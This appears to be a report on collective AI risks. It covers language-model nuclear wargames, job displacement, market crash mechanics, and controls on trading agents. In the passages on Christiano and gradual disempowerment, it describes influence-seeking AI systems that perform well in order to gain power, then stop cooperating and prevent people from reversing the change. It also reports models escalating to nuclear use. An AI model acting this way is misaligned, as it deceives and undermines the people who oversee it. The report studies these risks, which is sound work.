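With no real case to study, researchers have turned to wargames. The closest to the flash-war argument is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), where players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. The combination is worrying because a commander who wants to look determined may hand more decisions to machines at the most dangerous moment of a crisis.

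RAND called its study exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often such escalation would occur. The outcome also depended on the organisers' assumptions about machines that did not yet exist, so the game did not measure how any real weapon would react. It does show that experienced planners can end up in a flash war without intending to.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the newer experiments instead examine what language models would do if they led or advised a state. Their results are relevant to the minutes after a fast exchange, when commanders have to decide what it meant and may consult software. The models in these games take turns and have time to reason, so the results concern their judgement and not how weapons interact at machine speed.

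In an early and influential 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models led invented nations and could negotiate, trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that every model escalated at first and most occasionally chose extreme violence. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

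In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran much longer games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The possible actions ranged from surrender, through conventional fighting and nuclear threats, to all-out nuclear war.

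The tournament consisted of 21 games and 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

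GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and typically went no further than nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and typically went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted the earlier restraint and predicted a conventional attack.

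The deadline may be only part of the reason for this change. Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes from those without. The deadlines also limited the number of turns in a game, not the time the model had to make each decision. The result suggests that a model can seem cautious in one test and be aggressive in another, but it does not show how models behave when they have no time to reason.

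In two of the games, the same model played both sides, which is relevant to the earlier evidence about similar agents. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These results suggest only that identical advisers could speed up a crisis or calm it, depending on the model, because each pairing played just one game.

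Payne also included accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was a mistake. This imitates accidental escalation well, because the rival has to guess whether the act was deliberate. But the accidents always escalated the conflict, and 86 per cent of games had at least one. With about 31 moves in an average game, this suggests that roughly one move in sixteen was an accident, if every move carried the same chance.

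Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament resulted from this rule. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises how the rule was designed and interpreted. The criticism is fair about those wars, since their number depends heavily on a probability that Payne chose. It does not affect the finding about concessions, because the models could make them on every turn.

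### Why the models escalated

The models' behaviour has several explanations, each with different consequences for armed forces. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect the training text. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. A model trained on these texts would learn the threats but not the doubts that officials express in private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

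League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, let them set their own goals and allowed any move they could describe, instead of a fixed list. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear use.

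They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Payne's transcripts give theirs some support. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this instruction as a reason to escalate. But the explanations are compatible, because a model may have learned from its training text that a leader told to win should threaten and strike.

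*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions, which did not mention civilians or ethics, said that the leadership expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when it was already certain to win without a strike. This result fits the combined account, because the game had both an explicit goal and a final turn, the two conditions under which models had escalated in the other studies.

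Touchent also found that irrelevant details could change the decision. When a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. A commander receiving the model's advice would have no reason to suspect that the language of its reasoning had determined that advice.

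Tests of single decisions show less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about nuclear crises, with real countries as the decision-makers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. None chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent. The difference from Payne's result is smaller than it looks, because a long game offers many opportunities for nuclear use. If each of 31 moves carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it.

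The models in that study were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asked only once could easily assume that the model would give the same answer again.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations. The simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage. Results depend heavily on the goals, deadlines and wording of each game, so the escalation rates are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would escalate. The more reliable finding is that a model's advice can change sharply for reasons its users would not notice.

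None of these studies tested the flash-war mechanism directly. A direct test would need two defence systems, built by separate teams that could not see each other's rules, reacting in real time to imperfect sensor data. Researchers could then vary the rules and the distance between the forces and count how often a false signal led to an exchange of fire.

### How automation could calm a crisis

Automation could also make war less likely, mainly by giving leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to confirm the warning, leaders have at most 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the warning in two minutes would raise that to 28. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that this appeals to some strategists because hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles are shortening the time available to respond. Very few scholars want machines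 to make the decision to launch.

Better information could also reduce the fear that leads states to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software for searching large amounts of intelligence could reassure leaders that a rival is not preparing an attack, and make a surprise attack harder to carry out. The same software could raise false alarms. Even years of perfect performance in peacetime would be a poor guide to its reliability in a crisis, because it would never have been tested on real preparations for a nuclear first strike, and no one has data on what those look like.

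Automation might also reduce the pressure to shoot by putting fewer people at risk. A pilot under threat may fire in self-defence, but a drone has no one aboard to protect. If drones are also cheap to replace, their owner should feel less pressure to use them before losing them, provided that the owner programs them to wait. Altmann and Sauer doubt that this would help overall. Leaders may start fights more readily when their own soldiers are safe, and a swarm that attacks first from many directions is hard to stop. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

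Which effect is stronger probably depends on how secure a state feels. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a first strike can wait for a second radar reading, while one that fears losing its missiles in the first few minutes has more reason to automate its response. Horowitz and colleagues expect states with this fear to accept the riskiest forms of automation, and they cite China as a state that has it. In 2019, Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and they were investing in AI partly to detect an attack sooner.

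## How does this differ from machines displacing workers?

When a trader loses a job to a trading agent, economists call it labour displacement, meaning that machines take over tasks that people used to do. One agent is enough to replace the trader. Automation also harms an investor who loses money when hundreds of such agents sell at once, but that loss happens only when many agents act together.

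### Tasks lost and tasks gained

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each performed by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). Two other effects can offset the loss of work. Automation makes firms more productive, which can raise demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

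A firm's wage bill equals its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) multiplied by workers' share of it. Suppose machines take over a third of the workers' tasks, output rises by a fifth, and the firm later creates some new tasks for people.

| Stage | Value added | Workers' share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10 million | 60% | $6.0 million |
| After automation | $12 million | 40% | $4.8 million |
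| After new tasks appear | $12 million | 50% | $6.0 million |

Without the new tasks, value added would have to reach $15 million to restore the original wage bill. Automation can therefore make a firm more productive and still reduce its demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, new tasks appeared more slowly, and productivity growth weakened.

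*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* measures how exposed workers' tasks were to AI from 2010 to 2023 and finds that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. The loss was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few of a job's tasks. A worker can spend more time on the other seven tasks if AI completely takes over three out of ten, but has no unaffected task to move to if AI does 30 per cent of every task. Most of that period came before language models were in wide use, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

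### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training, estimated in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the shortfall came from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

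Young people may be the most affected. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

These figures do not show that AI is the cause. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Comparing industries does not rule out these other causes, because technology companies both use AI heavily and hired heavily during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumed trend, since it is the gap between actual white-collar employment of about 31.9 million and the 33.4 million on the trend line. If growth after 2019 had naturally slowed by a quarter of a percentage point a year, the gap would be only about 0.9 million.

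RAISE US is not neutral either. It started with more than $500 million to spend, largely on education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Other data fit a slowdown in hiring better than widespread layoffs. Gould (2026) reports in *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* that US layoffs fell slightly and hiring rose slightly in September 2026, but that people entering the labour market still struggled to find work. This pattern is consistent with displacement by AI, but also with employers being cautious about hiring.

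### One trading desk, two problems

Suppose ten banks each employ 20 bond traders, and agents gradually take over quoting prices, managing risk and placing orders. Each year three traders leave each bank, and the banks hire no replacements. After six years, 20 of the 200 jobs remain, although no bank has laid anyone off. Then one morning a data supplier that serves all ten banks publishes a wrong inflation figure.

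| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The supplier publishes the wrong figure |
| 10:00:01 | Agents at all ten banks begin to sell |
| 10:00:05 | Bond prices have fallen by 3 per cent |
| 10:00:30 | The first human trader notices |
| 10:02 | The supplier corrects the figure |
| 10:20 | Prices are nearly back to where they started |

Either problem could have occurred without the other. If the banks had moved all 200 traders to other work and still let the agents trade, prices would have fallen just as fast. If each bank's agents had used different data, the 180 jobs would still have disappeared, but one supplier's mistake would have moved prices much less.

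| | Labour displacement | Collective shift |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Who or what does a task | How agents' actions combine |
| Usual timescale | Years | Seconds to days |
| Visibility | Gradual, and hard to attribute to AI | Obvious during the event, often hidden beforehand |
| Reversibility | Slow, because skills and career paths disappear | Often quick in markets, sometimes impossible in war |
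| Main remedies | Training, income support, new jobs | Limits, greater variety, halts |

Displacement is hard to see because it is spread over many months and employers. Measuring it requires knowing who is unemployed, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as surprisingly difficult. Layoff counts omit graduates who never get a first job. Labour statistics can also miss the jobs that new technologies create, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains, so both the losses and the gains in the task model are uncertain.

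Every trader can see a 3 per cent fall in bond prices at once, but the fall would not show up in monthly employment figures. The shared supplier that made it possible might have gone unnoticed for years.

The usual remedies for displacement take years. *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in shrinking occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. The economy might gain more jobs than it loses, but only about one in seven of these workers could move to a new job with little or no retraining. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, wants governments to create jobs in areas such as care and education instead of relying on cash payments.

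None of this would have stopped the agents at 10:00:01. A trading halt could have stopped them, but it would not have restored any of the 180 jobs.

### What is lost when people leave

Although the two problems are different, replacing people can make a collective shift more likely, partly because people's judgements vary. If the 200 traders' errors correlated as weakly as those reported for human forecasters, the traders would be equivalent to between three and ten independent ones. At the correlation measured in the trading scenarios, ten language-model agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks.

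People also hesitate. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a run, some systems survived because human investors were slow to exit, but collapsed when faster AI investors replaced them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and that those people can question or refuse orders. A government that replaced them with machines would no longer face that restraint. In a crisis between states, an officer can likewise hold back when a warning looks wrong.

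The people who remain may also be unable to take over when the agents fail. In the example, two traders at each bank would have to do work that once took 20, and younger people would have had little chance to learn it. The decline in entry-level hiring matters even if the economy creates enough other jobs, because someone who became a care worker instead of a trader could not step in to price bonds.

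Replacing people with machines does not always make a system less stable. In the market experiments described earlier, people herded more than language models did and produced larger bubbles. The effect of replacing a trader depends on whether that trader would have questioned the crowd or followed it.

### A sudden failure and a slow loss

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes how growing dependence on machines could end in a sudden breakdown. Companies, police forces and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well. Training may also produce some systems that seek influence, meaning control over resources and decisions. These would do their jobs properly at first, because good performance helps them gain influence. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from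 what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

In his scenario, the catastrophe probably begins with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail and make the disturbance worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, and frightened people add to the damage. Systems that seek influence also stop cooperating, because they now gain more by securing control of whatever remains afterwards.

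The cascade combines a common shock with a feedback loop and does not require any system to want power. The market crashes show that this combination can happen. The claim that people could never recover is more speculative, because it also requires that people depend on machines to an extreme degree and cannot remove the AI systems. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he acknowledged that any precise account of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true.

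He also thought that preventing small failures could have a downside, because society might then get no medium-sized warning before a disaster. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he said the dependence would be hard to undo because people who had delegated work to billions of AI workers would have no alternative workforce, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change.

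Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a shock or a power-seeking AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the US, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to consider what people want. This could happen even if each firm or ministry has a good reason for replacing its staff and every AI system does what its owner asked.

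Income support would not fully solve this problem and might make it worse. Citizens would depend on the state for payments, while the state could tax AI companies and no longer depend on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less accountable to the public. The comparison partly supports the argument, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway has earned a lot from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived.

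*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues also depends on new human tasks appearing too slowly to preserve people's economic role, and on voters failing to protect their influence while they still have it. Current employment figures cannot settle whether either will happen, and a gap of 1.5 million jobs is little evidence of whether a government still needs its citizens.

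A correlated automation failure would have a recognisable beginning, when someone might try to shut systems down. Gradual disempowerment would have no such moment, and ordinary economic measures could look excellent throughout. But *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions, including the displacement of workers, could gradually weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Neither correlated failure nor gradual disempowerment has happened, and the evidence for both is mainly arguments and partial historical parallels.

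### When people move fast and jobs go suddenly

People can cause large, sudden shifts without automated agents. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served many US technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

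The customers had all read the same announcement, and many got the same advice to leave from their venture capital investors. Most of the money was above the $250,000 deposit insurance limit, so anyone who stayed while others left risked a loss. On 12 March the US government removed that reason to run by promising to protect every deposit at the bank. This remedy did not depend on whether the depositors were people or machines.

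Automation would still have made a difference. The run paused overnight, which gave regulators several hours to prepare. If agents had managed the start-ups' cash and read the same announcement, they might have emptied the bank on the first afternoon.

Jobs can also disappear quickly. US employers cut more than 20 million jobs in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. AI could cause a smaller wave of job losses if a new model made the same task cheap for thousands of firms at once, or if companies cut staff because their competitors had done so. Hiring agents built on the same model might freeze recruitment at many firms in response to the same economic report, which would be both a collective shift among agents and a loss of jobs for people.

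A better way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether spreading the same actions over a longer period would prevent most of the harm. Neither speed nor the presence of machines reliably separates them. If the ten banks' agents had sold their bonds over a week, buyers would have had time to respond and the supplier would have corrected its mistake, so most of the price fall would not have happened. If the banks had taken twelve years instead of six to stop replacing their traders, the same 180 jobs would eventually have been lost.

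The test gives a less clear answer for a wave of layoffs, because timing causes part of the harm. People who lose their jobs together compete for the same vacancies, and they spend less, which can lead to layoffs elsewhere. Slowing the layoffs reduces this extra harm. US law slows them to a limited extent by requiring most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The notice gives workers time to look for other work, but it does not save their current jobs.

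## What can stop a runaway collective shift in a market?

If slowing a wave of selling prevents most of its harm, the bluntest remedy is to pause trading. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across a market when prices pass a set limit. Other safeguards now apply to individual shares, firms or orders.

| Brake | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
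| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | US share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20 per cent |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | A large company's share price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5 per cent above or below its average over the last five minutes | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Pre-trade limit | An order exceeds a preset limit on size, credit or capital | The broker's system rejects the order |
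| Kill switch | A person or a rule identifies an agent or firm as out of control | The system cancels its waiting orders and blocks new ones |

Each trigger leaves gaps, and none measures whether agents are acting together. If a company makes up 1 per cent of the S&P 500 and its shares lose half their value, that alone lowers the index by only 0.5 per cent, too little to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. If a thousand customers each sell 300 shares, every order can pass its broker's limits.

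The law already requires some safeguards. Wang and Saxena cite a US rule that makes brokers block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and an EU rule that requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

### Halts in practice

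In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted US share trading on four days. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent, and the index did not fall as far as 13 per cent on any of those days. This fits the idea that a pause gives buyers time to return. But nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, and the index still closed 12 per cent down on 16 March.

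On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down worked much less well. It paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly soon after the market opened. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a company's shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they need to know the basket's prices and be able to trade it. With so many shares paused or not yet open, they withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell more than 20 per cent while the index was down about 5 per cent. Some funds reopened, hit a new limit and paused again. Exchanges later changed how paused shares and funds reopen.

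A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of the new rule. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached the 7 per cent limit only a minute or two after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

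The likely reason is what traders call the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash that day might normally wait for a better price. If the index is down 6 per cent and the market will close at 7 per cent, waiting could mean not selling at all, so the investor sells immediately and pushes the index closer to the limit. China's two limits were so close together that buyers had little room to stop the fall after the first pause. A weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the fall.

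The United States had a milder version of this on 27 October 1997. The Dow fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. Within about 25 minutes of reopening, the index fell another 200 points, which closed the market early. Prices regained more than half of the loss the next day.

Automated agents could make the magnet effect stronger. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained volatility from high-frequency trading, but they argue that more capable AI could anticipate fixed rules and trade around them. Nobody has yet observed AI doing this in a real market, but the Chinese case shows that people do it, even when they have only minutes to work out that they could be locked in.

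### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (September 2026) tested several ways to stop a runaway shift among agents built on language models. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model held 300 shares and received each of 108 market descriptions three times. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. When they received the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

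Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on real hoaxes. In 2000 a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes, and all three models sold every time they were shown a version of it. On the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time when the tweet referred to "the President", but only 28 per cent of the time when it named Barack Obama. Gemini had apparently learned about that particular hoax without learning how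 to judge a new one.

The next step was a simulated market in one share worth $100, which ran for an hour in steps of one second. Some traders bought whenever the price was below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Under steady selling, the price stops falling when their purchases match the sales:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

| Source of sales | Shares sold | Time taken | Fall from the formula | Deepest fall in the simulation |
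|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large selling program, like the one in 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the fake report | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sold fewer shares than the ordinary program but caused a much deeper fall, mainly because they sold in less than half the time. Each agent took 240 seconds to decide, the delay Wang and Saxena had measured in a popular published design, and then sold everything in one order. The formula underestimates the agents' effect, probably because their orders arrived unevenly. Several large orders close together push the price well below its average level, especially here, because each sale moved the price further when the market was volatile.

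Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. The fake report caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run for all three models.

Agents could also worsen a fall that began elsewhere. In the crash described earlier, 400 DeepSeek agents sold alongside the large selling program as their losses grew, and the fall deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. With Gemini agents the fall was 10.8 per cent, and with Luna agents it stayed at 9.2 per cent.

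The simulated share was thinly traded. Wang and Saxena calculate that in a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents would cause a crash, and note that this is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts. The comparison makes a crash look easier than it would be, because each simulated agent held $30,000 of one share, while Robinhood's agent accounts held about $1,700 each. To match the simulation, roughly 18 per cent of all the money in those accounts would have to be invested in the same share and managed by agents that all sold on the same report.

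### Why the exchange pause missed the crash

Wang and Saxena added Limit Up-Limit Down to the market, but it did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake report. These runs covered all three models, with 200 or 400 agents. The price still fell 8.2 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents.

The crash did not trigger the pause because the pause's price limit moves with recent prices. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, since it covers one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96. The lower limit is 5 per cent below that, at $91.96, so the price is still just above it. If the same fall had taken one minute, the average would have been $99.20 and the limit $94.24, so the price would have hit the limit on the way down. Even then, trading stops only if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds.

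Agents that take four minutes to decide therefore sell at about the speed that this rule fails to catch. The crash caused by the large selling program did trigger the rule, about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened that fall from 9.2 to 12.9 per cent.

### Controls outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that apply to the agents themselves. An automatic freeze stops an agent's new orders for ten minutes when the price drops unusually fast within a minute. Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position. Neither control has to wait for the language model. The third, corroboration, lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it.

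The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake report | Ordinary selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

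The freeze and hard limits together removed nearly all of the agents' effect. They did not prevent the 9.2 per cent crash, because other traders caused it. Corroboration worked only against the false report, since the agents in the other two cases were reacting to prices. It is also easy to defeat if one news outlet copies another. When corroboration failed for half of the agents, the false report still crashed the market in 88 per cent of runs.

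The freeze succeeded partly because it is much more sensitive than the exchange pause. It was triggered by a fall of three times the normal one-minute variation, probably around 0.2 per cent in this market. An exchange could not stop all trading for every fall of that size, but a broker can stop its customers' agents with less disruption. In an hour with no shock, the freeze still stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

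The effect of a loss limit also depends on what an agent does when it reaches the limit. Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit, which halts the agent, with a stop-loss, which sells its holding. At the same 3 per cent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. A stop-loss can protect a single investor, but when many agents used one, their sales set off further sales, in the same feedback loop as portfolio insurance in 1987 and the crypto liquidations of October 2025.

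None of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a trading freeze that works without the model, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. A real broker would still apply its own pre-trade limits to these agents, but these usually cover order size and the customer's ability to pay.

The controls may work less well in a market where traders adapt. The simulated agents followed fixed probabilities taken from the models' earlier answers, and the other traders bought by formula. None of them could rush to sell before a freeze, so the experiment could not produce the magnet effect seen in China. In a smaller check, Luna made each decision live, with prices that its own agents had moved. The market crashed about as often as in the main simulation, which is stronger evidence for the explanation of the crash than for the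 effectiveness of the controls.

### Varied models or varied execution?

Controls like these act once a shift has begun, but another approach is to make agents less alike beforehand. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated automated wealth management, in which agents choose investments for many clients, check the risk every day and place the trades. In the standard version, the agents managed 5 per cent of the market and one supplier's model served about 80 per cent of clients.

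Half of the agents also reduced their clients' holdings when the market became more volatile, and 30 per cent halved a client's holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, and the standard figure was 1.4 per cent.

| Change to the agents | Effect on that figure |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models instead of one dominant model | No measurable change |
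| More advice tailored to each client | 3 to 6 per cent larger |
| Each trade spread over five days | 24 per cent smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52 per cent smaller |
| A cap on agents' share of trading when their combined trades are large | 27 to 59 per cent smaller, depending on the cap |
| Slower trades, varied settings and a moderate cap together | 63 per cent smaller |

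Varying the models did little because their recommendations mostly moved money from one share to another. If a model ranks Apple above Ford, its clients sell Ford and buy Apple, which changes both prices but hardly affects the market as a whole. A rule to reduce risk when volatility rises makes clients sell Apple and Ford together, whichever model they use. If the rule's settings vary, one client's agent sells at 15 per cent volatility and another's at 20, so the sales do not all happen on the same day.

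The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When they all followed a volatility rule, varying their settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. When they all followed a loss rule, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34 per cent, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Loss rules already took effect at different times because clients held different amounts of shares. Each one caused a large sale, which did less damage when it was spread out.

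The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. Under it, the cap applied on 0.7 per cent of days, compared with 14.6 per cent when the cap was the only control. In a replay of the 2020 crash in which agents managed a tenth of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without these controls and by 2.5 points with them.

The finding about models depends partly on how Kohli built the simulation. The agents' opinions about different shares were mostly unrelated, so they tended to cancel out across the market. If a language model instead produced a negative outlook for the whole economy, it would make its clients sell everything. The agents also followed fixed rules, with correlations taken from studies of real models, so the simulation could not reveal a shared behaviour that nobody had already measured. It is therefore stronger evidence for varying the agents'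 risk rules than against varying their models.

### When diversity helps

Kohli also tested misleading information, and the benefit of diversity depended on how many models received it. When it reached every model, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent with one dominant model and 1.3 per cent with ten equal ones. When it reached only one model, the market fell by 1.05 per cent if that model was the dominant one and by 0.19 per cent if it was one of the ten equal models.

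Diversity therefore works like having several suppliers of a machine part. It limits the damage if one supplier makes a bad batch, but not if they all work from the same faulty drawing. The trading experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* suggest the same.

Wang and Saxena's results fit this account. Mixing their three models did not stop the crash after the fake report, because all three usually sold on it. But the mixture reduced the deepened crash from 17.3 per cent to 12.8 per cent, because Luna did not sell on falling prices. Models have to differ in how they respond to the particular shock, and using models from different companies does not guarantee that.

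Telling some agents to invest as long-term savers and others as day traders had mixed effects. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake report then crashed the market in only 4 per cent of runs, but with 400 it still caused a crash in every run. The same change made Luna less safe. Its agents had previously ignored falling prices, but those told to follow trends sold as prices fell, and the ordinary selling program now caused a crash in every run with 400 agents.

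Another proposed remedy is to add random noise to each agent's information. Kohli found that noise in the agents' opinions made them trade far more often, cost clients up to 2.3 per cent a year and slightly worsened the largest falls.

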